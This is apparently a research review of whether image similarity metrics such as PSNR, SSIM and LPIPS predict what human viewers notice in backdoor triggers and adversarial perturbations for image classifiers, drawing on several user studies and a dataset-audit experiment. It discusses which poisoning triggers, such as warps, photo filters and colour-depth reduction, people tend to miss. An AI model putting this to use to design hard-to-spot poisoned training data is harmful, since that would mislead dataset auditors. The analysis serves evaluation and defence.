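To check whether a metric predicts what people notice, a researcher needs many different triggers, scored by the same software and judged by the same kind of viewer. Attack papers compare only a handful of triggers, but Liu and colleagues tested many more in *Hide and Seek*. They found that the usual metrics rank attacks by visibility fairly well when viewers have the original image beside the altered one, and considerably worse when they don't.

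### The design

Liu and colleagues re-created ten backdoor attacks and ten evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples against unpoisoned models. Some backdoor attacks have more than one version, for a total of 23 settings. About half add faint noise to the whole image. Five paste in a patch, such as a small square, a watermark or a picture of a mug. The others transform the whole image, for instance with a warp, a photo filter or a second image laid over it.

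They applied every attack to six datasets. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (traffic signs) contain tiny photographs, and ImageNet contains larger ones. The other three contain digits: house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN), computer-generated digits on varied backgrounds (SYNDIGIT), and handwritten digits combined with patches of colour photographs (MNIST-M). For each attack, they made 1,000 altered images per dataset and scored them with 24 metrics, including Lp distances, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

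The viewers were final-year and graduate computer science students at three institutions. Over six weeks they returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 judgements, split almost evenly between the informed, knowledgeable and referenceless conditions. In the informed condition, students said whether the two images in each pair looked identical. One in ten pairs contained identical images. In the other two conditions, students marked each of 20 single images as benign or suspicious. The knowledgeable group first saw three clean images from the same dataset.

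The students worked quickly, taking a median of 91 seconds for 20 pairs and 66 seconds for 20 single images with clean examples, or just over three seconds per single image.

Liu and colleagues had first tried workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, buying 200 questionnaires at $0.50 each from workers with approval rates above 95%. Each questionnaire included four check pairs, two of identical images and two of completely different ones. The workers called about half of each kind "different", as random guessing would produce, so the researchers abandoned the plan. Without the check pairs, the same answers could have been mistaken for evidence that people detect every attack at chance level.

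### What the students noticed

The detection rate is the share of altered images that the students called different, unnatural or malicious. The table gives the average rate over all attacks and the rates for three individual attacks.

| | Original alongside | Clean examples | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Pasted square | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Instagram filter | 98.6% | 33–39% | 33–39% |
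| WaNet warp | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| Clean images flagged | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

Most attacks were easy to see next to the original. Students noticed 17 of the 23 settings more than 70% of the time, and 11 of them more than 85% of the time. They noticed patches most often in all three conditions, with average detection rates of 89% to 93%.

Noise was harder to see, but students still noticed the noise of evasion attacks 62.0% of the time beside the original image and 49.4% of the time with only clean examples for comparison. They noticed backdoor noise more often, 70% to 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues explain that a backdoor needs a pattern that a model can learn reliably, which seems to require stronger noise than fooling an ordinary model does.

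These rates also show that a PSNR just above the 30 dB limit used in some attack papers is no sign that a viewer with the original will miss the change. Six of the evasion attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, and their average PSNRs were between 30.4 and 32.8 dB. The 62.0% average detection rate for noise covers these six and three others. One of the three, Carlini and Wagner's attack, searches for the smallest change that works. It had a PSNR of 44.3 dB and the lowest detection rate in the informed condition, 23.3%. Without it, the average rises to about 67%.

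The warp is the only backdoor trigger in the table that students usually missed even when they saw it beside the original. In this independent test, students in the knowledgeable condition detected it 17.8% of the time, much less than the 61.4% in the test by its inventors, Nguyen and Tran. Nguyen and Tran's viewers knew to look for warping, while the students were looking for anything suspicious among images from many attacks. The students also flagged clean images slightly less often, 12.5% of the time compared with 17.4%.

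### Better eyes or readier flagging?

On average, students without any reference flagged more of the altered images (67.9%) than those with clean examples (62.2%). Liu and colleagues had expected the opposite. They concluded that their results contradict the common claim that novices who don't know the dataset are likely to miss attacks.

However, students without a reference also flagged nearly twice as many clean images as students with clean examples did. Sensitivity (d′) is about 2.3 with the original, 1.5 with clean examples and 1.2 with no reference, and response bias is 0.46, 0.42 and 0.13 respectively. Students without a reference detected more altered images than those with clean examples because they flagged images more readily. If they had flagged only 12.5% of the clean images, as the group with examples did, then with a d′ of 1.2 they would have caught about 51% of the altered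 ones instead of 68%.

A simpler calculation that doesn't assume bell curves ranks the three conditions in the same order. If half the images had been clean, viewers would have judged 85% of all the images correctly with the original for comparison, 75% with clean examples and 72% with no reference.

The d′ values are approximate because they come from rates pooled across attacks, people and datasets. Students almost always caught some attacks and mostly missed others, people had different cutoffs, and the datasets had different clean images. The value for the informed condition is only loosely comparable with the other two because students in that condition judged whether a pair of images differed, not whether a single image was suspicious. The two single-image conditions are easier to compare. The gap between their values is 0.28, about four times its standard error if a tenth of their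 images were clean, as in the informed condition. This calculation treats all answers as independent, so the true ratio is smaller.

Students are only modestly worse at detecting triggers without clean examples for reference, and not for every trigger. For the warp, d′ is about 0.2 with clean examples and 0.3 without them. Students flagged warped images only slightly more often than clean ones in both conditions, and the rise in their flagging rate from 17.8% to 32.6% reflects a greater readiness to flag any image. The Instagram filter has a d′ between 0.3 and 0.9 in these conditions, compared with 3.8 when the original is shown alongside.

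Novices caught more of the altered images, as Liu and colleagues say, but they also rejected almost a quarter of the clean ones. Whether that makes them better inspectors depends on how much those false rejections matter.

### How well the metrics rank the attacks

To compare metrics with viewers, the researchers ranked the 23 settings twice, once by average score and once by detection rate, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists. If no settings are tied, it is

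ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of settings and D is the difference between a setting's places on the two lists. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. PSNR and SSIM should have negative correlations, because a higher score means a smaller change. L2, L∞ and LPIPS should have positive ones.

| Metric | Original alongside | Clean examples | No reference |
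|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

All five metrics did best when students could see the original, as expected of full-reference metrics. Eleven of the 24 metrics had correlations stronger than 0.7 in that condition, and none did in the other two.

The formula also gives the typical gap between a setting's two places. For PSNR it is about 4 places out of 23 with the original, 6 with clean examples and 7 with no reference. For two unrelated lists it would be about 9. (These are root-mean-square gaps, which give extra weight to large misses.)

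Liu and colleagues also report Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of settings the two lists put in the same order. For two attacks picked at random, guessing that students would notice the one with the lower PSNR more often would be right about 84% of the time when students had the original, 74% when they had clean examples and 70% when they had no reference. Guessing from LPIPS would be right 82%, 75% and 73% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so both metrics predict what viewers notice better than chance, even when the viewers have no original.

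L0 and L1 did much worse. L1's correlations were 0.49, 0.22 and 0.14, and L0's were −0.16, −0.35 and −0.30. L0's negative correlations mean that students tended, if anything, to notice an attack more often when it changed fewer values, which makes sense because patches change the fewest values and are the easiest to see.

How readily the students flagged images has little effect on these correlations. Within each condition, the same students viewed all the attacks, along with mostly the same clean images, so ranking the attacks by detection rate gives roughly the same order as ranking them by d′.

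### What a correlation over 23 settings can show

A rank correlation depends only on order. If students had noticed every attack half as often, the correlations would be the same. A correlation of −0.82 therefore doesn't identify a PSNR above which people stop noticing a trigger, and it can't support an attack paper's claim that its trigger is invisible at 35 dB. It suggests at most that a trigger with a PSNR of 35 dB is probably harder to see beside the original than one with a PSNR of 25 dB.

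The sample of 23 is also small. A rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.82 runs from 0.61 to 0.92, and for one of 0.48 it runs from 0.07 to 0.75. Correlations weaker than about 0.41, such as the 0.38 for L∞ in the referenceless condition, are compatible with no relation. The difference between LPIPS (0.59) and PSNR (0.48) in the same condition is small compared with this uncertainty, so the study is weak evidence that LPIPS is the better guide. Because the study compared 24 metrics, the top metric's ranking is also partly due to luck.

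The intervals are calculated as if the 23 settings were unrelated, but many are very similar, so the number of distinct changes is well below 23. Six of the noise attacks are variants of one method with the same limit on pixel changes, and two of the patches are black-and-white squares of the same size.

A different selection of attacks could also have produced quite different correlations. A single setting that ranks first on one list and eighteenth on the other lowers the correlation by 0.14. The Instagram filter is probably such a case. It had the worst PSNR of all 23 settings, 12.6 dB, yet students who didn't have the original image flagged it much less often than the average attack. The pasted square had a better PSNR, 19.0 dB, and they flagged it nearly every time. If Liu and colleagues had included five photo filters and one patch, instead of one filter and five patches, PSNR would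 probably have looked like a much worse predictor.

The 24 metrics are also not independent of one another. In this study, for example, PSNR and SSIM had rank correlations of −0.92 and −0.86 with mean squared error.

Each of the 23 points is an average over many images, so the correlations don't show whether a metric can predict which images from a single attack will attract attention.

### Image size and content

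The dataset affected what students noticed much more than it affected the metrics' scores. The metrics ranked the attacks similarly on all six datasets, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the dataset did not significantly affect the scores. But with clean examples for comparison, students found small patches, blended pictures and warps harder to notice in ImageNet photographs than in the tiny images. Noise was also harder to see in ImageNet photographs, which are full of detail. On SYNDIGIT, which has simple digits and clean backgrounds, students noticed most attacks easily, whatever the kind of change.

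ImageNet differs from the other datasets in both image size and content, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The questionnaire also scaled the images differently. It showed ImageNet photographs at 200×200 pixels, slightly smaller than usual, and enlarged the small images to four times their width. A 4×4 patch on a 32×32 image therefore appeared 16 pixels wide. If the patch was also 4×4 on a 224×224 photograph, it appeared less than 4 pixels wide and was much harder for the students to see.

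Liu and colleagues list a small altered region among the things that make an attack hard to notice. That fits the ImageNet patches, which were small enough to overlook. Across their attacks, however, patches altered the smallest regions and were the most visible.

Students also found clean images more suspicious in some datasets than in others. They flagged 30.3% of the clean MNIST-M images when they had examples and 48.8% when they had none. For ImageNet, the error rate stayed below 5.5% in all three conditions. People know what ordinary photographs look like, so three examples add little, but a handwritten digit on a patch of a colour photograph looks odd to people who haven't seen others like it. The drop in sensitivity without references may therefore come mostly from the unfamiliar datasets.

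The comparisons between datasets are less precise than the overall averages. If the questionnaires spread the attacks and datasets evenly, each attack-dataset combination had at most 74 answers per condition, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points.

### Limits of the study

The viewers were computer-science students, some of whom already knew about attacks on image classifiers. Liu and colleagues chose them because they resemble the people who run such systems. The students may be better than the general public at spotting triggers, but they spent only a few seconds on each image, and a professional auditor might take longer. The 1,526 figure is the number of questionnaires, so there may have been fewer viewers.

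Nine out of ten pairs in the informed condition contained a real change. Students who noticed this could have started to expect differences, which would raise the detection rate. The false-alarm rate was only 5.2%, which suggests that they did not guess freely.

Enlarging the small images probably made many triggers easier to see. The choice is reasonable because an auditor would also have to enlarge such images, but the detection rates apply only to the display size used.

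The attacks behind these correlations date from 2021 or earlier. They include only three of the ten that Tajalli and colleagues measured in 2026: the *BadNets* patch, the blended picture and the warp. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about newer triggers, especially those designed using SSIM or LPIPS.

### Newer studies

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the study with backdoor triggers. Tajalli and colleagues used ten image metrics but no human viewers, and they call such metrics "imperfect proxies for human perception". *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* tests only one trigger on people, which is too few to correlate metric scores with what people notice. The closest newer evidence comes from studies of evasion attacks and other uses of image noise.

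The largest of these studies, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), tested six evasion attacks that recolour a photograph or redraw parts of it with an image generator, with no limit on the size of the pixel changes. The researchers recruited 346 viewers through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and avoided the trouble that Liu and colleagues had with paid workers by screening strictly. Candidates had to pass a colour-vision test and a trial task, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed repeated attention checks. For the first attack, they invited 128 people and kept 74.

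Each viewer rated 50 altered and 50 untouched ImageNet photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), without seeing the originals of the altered ones. Untouched photographs averaged 0.87 and altered ones −1.26. The most convincing attack averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the untouched photographs shown with it. The researchers had decided to call an attack imperceptible if it scored within 0.2 points of the untouched photographs, and none of the six attacks did.

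One attack, a shift in hue and saturation, appears in both studies. Liu and colleagues suggest that such changes could fool people who don't have the original to compare, because the picture still looks natural. But in *SCOOTER*, viewers' ratings of the shifted photographs averaged −1.06, close to "probably modified". Those viewers had read an explanation that mentioned filters and recolouring, and the attack had to fool an especially robust model, which may have required stronger shifts.

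Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether a metric can predict the rating of an individual image, which the correlations in *Hide and Seek* don't show. For each attack, they compared the average rating of each altered image with its scores on 15 full-reference metrics. The table gives the best metric for each attack, with signs set so that a positive correlation means the metric agrees with viewers.

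| Attack | What it does to the picture | Best metric | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | TOPIQ | 0.46 |
| DiffAttack | Redraws edges and textures | TOPIQ | 0.27 |
| cAdv | Adds patches of colour | PieAPP | 0.17 |
| NCF | Recolours objects and background | PSNR | 0.15 |
| ACA | Redraws the whole scene | TOPIQ | 0.14 |
| AdvPP | Sharpens edges, distorts background | TOPIQ | 0.10 |

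TOPIQ and PieAPP are learned quality metrics that backdoor papers rarely use. For the hue shift, TOPIQ reached a correlation of 0.46, while SSIM reached only 0.07. PSNR was the best metric for NCF, but its correlation of 0.15 is too weak to be useful in practice.

The correlations are weak partly because of the ratings. The NCF images had fewer than two ratings each on average, so their mean ratings were too noisy for any metric to match closely. But the AdvPP images had about ten ratings each and still produced the lowest correlation in the table.

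These low figures are compatible with the much higher ones in *Hide and Seek*, because a metric can correctly rate a pasted square as more visible than a faint warp and still fail to identify which of 1,000 warped images looks wrong. Identifying individual images may matter more to a dataset auditor, since one strange image can be enough to start a search.

Two smaller tests used noise with a fixed L∞ limit. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each saw 40 images from four attacks, all limited to 16 out of 255, and chose the 20 that seemed most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 images were altered and viewers had to choose exactly half, so these figures rank the attacks but don't measure what share of the images people would notice unprompted.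 They do show that attacks with the same L∞ limit can look very different.

The other test, in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), used photographs of faces with added noise. People judged 60.8% of the images correctly when the noise limit was 8 out of 255, and did no better than chance when it was 4. The students in *Hide and Seek* who had clean examples would have scored about 68% on evasion noise if half the images were clean. Both results suggest that people can often see noise at a limit of 8, and the face test suggests that they may not see it at 4. Liu and colleagues also describe a limit of 8 as too strong to go unnoticed.

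## Why do the metrics work for some triggers and fail for others?

Two studies of adversarial perturbations, the small changes that make an unpoisoned model misclassify an image, tested different things, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be right. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) concluded that no Lp distance matches human judgements, and that neither SSIM nor a distance between neural-network features does any better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) reported a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and the share of people who noticed a change.

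### The same visibility, different scores

Sen and colleagues reasoned that if people judged images by a given metric, every kind of change would become noticeable at the same score. They recruited 68 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. The workers pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step and stopped when they could just see a difference. They had to remember the original but could go back to it. The researchers kept the 42 workers who passed all four attention checks.

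Of the ten kinds of change, two were adversarial noise. The other eight moved a chosen set of pixel values towards mid-grey by the same number of levels out of 255, in areas ranging from a single pixel to the whole picture. The table shows four of these on the panda, with scores calculated from the median level at which people noticed the change.

| Change | Values changed | Levels | L1 | L2 | L3 | PSNR |
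|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 scattered dots, all three colours | 288 | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 | 48.0 dB |
| 288 scattered dots, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 | 42.6 dB |
| Central square | 30,603 | 6 | 184,000 | 1,050 | 188 | 42.0 dB |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 2,550,000 | 4,920 | 613 | 28.6 dB |

All four rows describe a change that the median viewer could barely see, yet their PSNRs span 19 dB. A PSNR limit of 30 dB would accept dots far stronger than the ones people noticed, and reject a whole-image fade that they barely detected.

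Choosing a different p cannot fully solve the problem. The two sets of dots change the same number of values, so every Lp distance predicts that people will notice them at the same level. But people noticed the three-colour dots at 31 levels and the red ones only at 57.5. Visibility also depends on position. On the cat, people noticed 288 changed red values at 37 levels when they lay around the eyes, but only at 62 when they were scattered.

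Sen and colleagues found that L3 fitted best of the measures they tried. In the table, the largest L3 is 3.3 times the smallest, compared with 9 times for L2 and 285 times for L1. Their significance tests reject exact equality, but any simple formula would probably fail such a test with enough viewers. The size of the mismatch is more informative, and it is large for L1 and L2.

The network distance compared images using the last hidden layer of Inception V3, a standard image classifier, and the researchers had made the adversarial noise to fool that same network. As intended, the noise affected the network far more than it affected viewers, so the distance could be large before viewers typically noticed the noise. For the macaw, the median distance when viewers noticed the trigger was 13.6 for one kind of adversarial noise and 1.8 for scattered red dots.

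A network's final features are also suspect more generally, because they can be nearly identical for images that look different to people. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) started from random noise and altered it until a network's representation of it almost exactly matched that of a chosen photograph. They then asked people whether the result looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. For three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, people chose the photograph at most 5% of the time. Sen and colleagues did not test LPIPS, which compares several layers position by position.

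### Different strengths, rising scores

Laidlaw and colleagues used seven adversarial attacks, each at three strengths, on ImageNet photographs. Mechanical Turk workers saw the original and the altered image for one second each, in random order with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two images were the same. They also saw pairs of identical images, and called only 4.1% of those different. The table gives the share of altered pairs that the workers called different.

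| Attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with an L∞ limit | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Noise with an L2 limit | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to the JPEG coding | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Warping (StAdv) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| First attack with an LPIPS limit (PPGD) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Second attack with an LPIPS limit (LPA) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

For each of the 21 combinations, the researchers compared the average LPIPS with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation of 0.94 is between these two values across the combinations, so it does not describe individual images. They used AlexNet features without the fitted weights and took the square root of the usual sum, so a score of 0.5 in their paper corresponds to 0.25 in the standard formula with equal weights.

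One explanation for the conflict is that a metric can follow the strength of one kind of change but can't put different kinds on a common scale. Sen and colleagues held visibility constant, which removed strength from the comparison and left only the differences between kinds. Laidlaw and colleagues included a fourfold range of strengths for every attack, so a metric could do better in their comparison by distinguishing stronger versions of an attack from weaker ones.

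The published percentages allow a rough test of this. Each attack's limit doubles from weak to medium and again from medium to strong. A metric that ignored the kind of change and scored the three strengths 1, 2 and 4 would have a correlation of 0.83 with the share of people who noticed the change. Strength alone accounts for about 68% of the variation in the table (the square of the correlation), compared with about 88% for LPIPS.

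Most of the correlation with visibility comes from trigger strength, but LPIPS must also capture some of the differences between noise, warps and recolouring. Laidlaw and colleagues found that Lp distances varied widely across attacks that people noticed about equally often, whereas LPIPS gave those attacks similar scores. Strength therefore explains the results for Lp distances well, but slightly understates what LPIPS measures.

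LPIPS may provide a usable common scale for changes spread across an image, although at the same LPIPS limit of 1, people noticed 25% of the images from one attack and 45% of those from the other. (A limit only caps the score, so the average scores may have differed somewhat.) It may still fail on small patches, the simplest backdoor trigger. None of the seven attacks was a small patch, and when Jiang and colleagues scored a visible corner square, its LPIPS was lower than that of every trigger that covered the whole picture.

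### Noise compared with noise

*Hide and Seek* offers a more direct test, because Liu and colleagues also calculated their correlations for noise attacks alone, which make up 12 of their 23 settings. The table compares the rank correlations for all settings with those for noise alone, for viewers who had clean examples from the dataset but not the original image.

| Metric | All 23 settings | 12 noise settings |
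|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.59 | −0.80 |
| SSIM | −0.58 | −0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| L2 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| L1 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| L0 | −0.35 | 0.74 |
| L∞ | 0.54 | 0.05 |

In about 84% of pairs of noise attacks, viewers flagged the attack with the lower PSNR more often. The figure was 74% for pairs of attacks of any kind.

The improvement for PSNR is not conclusive by itself. With only twelve attacks, a rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from 0.42 to 0.94, which includes the 0.59 for all attacks. L0 and L1 are stronger evidence. The patches make L0's correlation negative across all attacks, but it is strongly positive among noise attacks, and only the mix of attacks differs between the two columns.

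L∞ measures the largest change to any single value. Across all attacks, it separates patches, which change some values drastically, from noise, which doesn't. It is nearly useless among noise attacks because most of them have the same limit on the largest change. The exceptions have larger maximum changes but are not more visible. One of them, Carlini and Wagner's attack, was the hardest of all 23 attacks to see when the altered image was beside the original.

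Viewers who had the original alongside noticed that attack's noise and the *WaNet* warp about equally often, but the noise had a PSNR of 44.3 dB and the warp 33.6 dB. A reader who relied on PSNR would expect the warp to be much easier to see.

Attacks with the same L∞ limit can also differ in visibility. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, four attacks had a limit of 16, and people picked out from 30% of one attack's images to 84% of another's. These rates are only relative, because every image in the test was manipulated. People picked out 32% of the images from M-Attack-V2, one of the least-noticed attacks, but 42% in a separate test that mixed its images with untouched ones.

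L2 explains part of the difference between the four attacks. L2 divided by image size was 0.057 and 0.060 for the two attacks that people picked most often, and 0.036 and 0.044 for the other two. But the order of L2 values was wrong for the top two. People picked the attack with the smaller L2 84% of the time and the other one 54% of the time.

Weakening a single attack had a more predictable effect. When M-Attack-V2's limit was halved from 16 to 8, the detection rate in the mixed test fell from 42% to 27.4% and false alarms rose from 2% to 6.9%. Sensitivity (d′) dropped from about 1.9 to 0.9.

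Even L1, which did badly in most of these comparisons, can match human judgment fairly well when the candidate images are similar. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) gave 20 people a small photograph and up to 20 altered versions made by one search program, and asked them to pick the five closest to the original. A typical person's selection differed from the group's average by 0.73 choices. The selection based on L1 differed from it by 1.18, so most of its five images still matched the group's choices.

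### Texture hides noise

Vision science offers several reasons why triggers with equal scores can look so different. One is masking, which makes a faint pattern harder to see on top of another pattern of similar coarseness. Grain that is invisible in grass or gravel shows up clearly in a blue sky or on a white wall. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the same point with sketches, which have no background texture to hide the noise.

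Masking matters most for noise triggers, faint blended pictures and triggers that reduce the number of shades. It also helps explain why Liu and colleagues' students found noise harder to see in detailed ImageNet photographs.

Among the noise attacks in *Hide and Seek*, SSIM predicted visibility no better than PSNR (−0.77 against −0.80). It should have an advantage, because it penalises the same grain more in a flat area than in a textured one, whereas PSNR ignores this masking effect. The advantage probably didn't show because each attack's score was averaged over the same datasets, with their usual mixture of busy and plain pictures, so masking affected all the attacks in much the same way. SSIM could still be better at judging single photographs.

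A noise trigger with an average PSNR of 32 dB across a folder may have almost the same PSNR on every picture. An auditor who looks at the pictures one at a time will still find it most easily in the few that show smooth areas, such as fog, snow or a studio background.

### Coarse patterns, fine grain and colour

People's sensitivity to a pattern also depends on its spatial frequency, the number of light and dark cycles in one degree of the visual field. (A fingernail at arm's length covers about a degree.) People are most sensitive to contrast at a few cycles per degree. Their sensitivity falls steeply for finer patterns, and the finest ones look evenly grey.

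On a typical desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch, seen from 60 centimetres, about 40 pixels fit into a degree of visual angle. The finest possible pattern, alternating light and dark pixels, has 20 cycles per degree, where the eye's sensitivity is well below its peak. If the image is enlarged four times, the same pattern has 5 cycles per degree and is far easier to see. Liu and colleagues enlarged their small images by this factor but showed the ImageNet photographs at close to normal size. Texture may therefore be only part of the reason the noise was harder to see in ImageNet, where it was also finer on the screen.

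Unlike visibility models, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS don't take the display or the viewing distance into account. Rearranging the pixel changes of a soft-striped trigger into fine grain would leave its PSNR unchanged. But broad stripes are much closer to the peak of human sensitivity than fine grain is, which helps explain why viewers in two separate tests found the striped trigger so easily.

People are poor judges of a gradual change over a large area. Borji notes that human vision responds to relative differences and contrast, not the exact intensity of a pixel. This is consistent with an odd result for the panda picture. People noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 levels but needed 9.5 levels when the same change covered the whole picture, even though every Lp distance except L∞ is larger for the whole-picture change at the same level. Only the square has an edge, and Sen and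 colleagues suspected that the panda's black-and-white fur made it stand out. The procedure may also have contributed, because the picture changed one step at a time and a slow fade is easy to miss.

People also see fine detail much better in brightness than in colour, which is why JPEG files often store colour at a lower resolution. But Lp distances and PSNR count a change in red, green or blue equally, whether or not it alters brightness. The red dots on the panda needed almost twice the change that the three-colour dots did, probably because changing only red affects brightness less.

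*BppAttack* relies on a related weakness. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the attack, cite earlier research showing that people are insensitive to small reductions in colour depth. They showed 40 people clean traffic signs and triggered ones with 32 shades per colour channel. The viewers missed 50.7% of the triggered signs and flagged 48.1% of the clean ones, a d′ of almost 0.

For *BppAttack*, the metrics match the viewers' judgments. Rounding values to 32 evenly spaced shades changes each one by at most about 4 levels, which gives a PSNR of about 40.6 dB for almost any photograph. This is why Tajalli and colleagues measured that figure and found that it hardly varied between their datasets. The match is limited, because another team's viewers detected *BppAttack* with a d′ of 1.6, although that team may have used fewer shades.

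### One conspicuous spot

Averaging over the whole image makes patches score as less visible than they are. The good fit of L3 in the panda experiment suggests that using a higher power partly corrects this, because it gives more weight to the largest differences. By L2, the 3×3 patch is a larger change than the faint grain of 8/255 on a 32×32 image, but a smaller one on a 224×224 image. The patch's L3 is 2.4 at both sizes, which is larger than the grain's 0.46 on the small image and 1.67 on the large one.

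Models of human vision often combine local differences in a similar way, with powers of about 3 or 4. L∞ is the limit as the power increases, and it measures only the largest change. This is too extreme, because an isolated dot must change much more than a big square for people to notice it. On the panda, L∞ was no more consistent than L2.

Lp distances don't account for where people look, whatever the value of p. People noticed the changes around the cat's eyes sooner than the scattered ones, although the two sets of changes have identical Lp distances at any given level. A patch on a face should therefore attract attention sooner than the same patch on the wallpaper behind it, even though the PSNR is the same if the pixels change by the same amounts.

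### A picture that moves slightly

A warp produces the opposite error. Suppose the left half of a 32×32 image is black and the right half white, and the boundary moves one pixel to the left. One column in 32 flips from black to white, so the mean squared error is 1/32 and the PSNR is only 15 dB. That is 7.5 dB worse than the 3×3 patch on an image of the same size, yet a viewer would see a picture that is half black and half white.

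Borji makes the same argument against Lp distances. A slight rotation or shift barely changes what people see, but it can produce a large Lp distance because pixels along every edge are compared with different pixels in the original. Removing a few important edges can change what a picture shows while producing only a small Lp distance.

The *WaNet* warp is smooth and slight, so its scores are not as bad as in this example, but it worsens them in the same way. SSIM and LPIPS penalize it less. In *Hide and Seek*, the warp had an SSIM of 0.983, higher than all but two of the 23 settings, and an LPIPS of only 0.003.

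People do, however, notice warps that distort a familiar shape, such as the circle of a traffic sign, though they tolerate movement that preserves shapes. Metrics don't account for which outlines should be round. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test, viewers judged 37% of the most strongly warped photographs to be different from the originals, despite seeing each image for only a second.

### Changes that look natural

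The remaining failures, which are unrelated to the eye's sensitivity, come from triggers that change a picture obviously but leave it looking like an ordinary photograph. A full-reference metric measures how much the picture differs from the original rather than whether it looks ordinary.

A similarity score depends on the original image, but a viewer who sees only the final picture judges it without the original, so no improvement to the formula can make the score a reliable measure of whether the picture looks natural. For example, one person may take a photograph with a warm filter switched on in the camera, while another gets an identical file by applying the filter afterwards to an untinted photograph. The first file is its own original, so its PSNR is infinite, while the second may score below 13 dB. The viewer will judge both the same way because the pictures are identical.

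People also discount an overall tint, much as they still see a sheet of paper as white under a yellow lamp. This helps explain why the Instagram filter was obvious beside the original image, but people usually accepted the filtered image when they saw it alone.

The same argument applies to inserted objects, such as the dog harnesses that viewers could not tell from real ones. A metric gives a large harness a poor score whether it looks convincing or badly drawn.

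The correlations in *Hide and Seek* show that metrics partly predict how people judge single images. This prediction works because large changes, especially noise and patches, often look unnatural. It fails for triggers designed to make a large change that suits the picture.

### A limited job for the metrics

Someone could accept all of this and still want to keep the metrics, because they are cheap and give the same score every time once their settings are fixed. Sen and colleagues paid 68 people $5 each, for about half an hour's work, to test 30 combinations of photograph and change, and then had to discard 26 people's answers. Liu and colleagues scored 138,000 altered images with 24 metrics, far more images than their students could have viewed.

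The metrics are also good at comparing different strengths of the same trigger. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, every increase in strength made each attack more noticeable. A researcher with five strengths of a noise trigger can use PSNR to rank them, to check that a new version of the code hasn't altered the images, or to decide which strengths to show to people. PSNR overstates the visibility of warps and understates that of patches, but its error is much the same for all five strengths, so it doesn't affect these comparisons.

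Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS in place of human judges to compare networks, then checked it against real people. For four networks trained on CIFAR-10 to resist adversarial noise, people matched the reconstructed image to the right photograph 99%, 96%, 82% and 39% of the time. LPIPS did so 92%, 87%, 54% and 4% of the time. LPIPS ranked the networks in the same order as people did, but the 4% figure, taken literally, would wrongly suggest that the last network's reconstructions almost never looked right to people.

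The comparison is fair only if the images, their size and the software stay the same and the researchers did not use the metric being compared to design the trigger.

The same improvement in a metric's score can reduce visibility by different amounts. Each halving of the pixel changes adds 6 dB to PSNR. But for noise with an L2 limit, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the first halving reduced the share of people who noticed the change from 51% to 12%, while the second reduced it only from 12% to 8%. That is close to the 4.1% who reported a difference between identical images.

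## Would someone auditing a dataset notice?

In most tests so far, viewers judged images without their labels, and many of the images were altered. Someone auditing a training set usually sees each image with its label, which makes some attacks much easier to find. But only a few images in a thousand may be poisoned, and that rarity makes all attacks harder to find.

### Professional inspectors

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to a real audit. It tested whether people could pick a clean subset out of a poisoned dataset, because many automatic defences need a small set of images known to be clean. One such defence stopped working when a single poisoned image got into its reference set of 100.

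The researchers made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each dataset. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each dataset, so that each inspector saw only one dataset. A web page showed each image with its label, and the inspector decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

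| What the attack changed | Attacks | Poisoned images missed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% | 2.7 |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% | 2.6 |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% | under 0.3 |

The inspectors also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. The d′ values in the table were calculated from these published averages, assuming the same false-alarm rate for every kind of attack.

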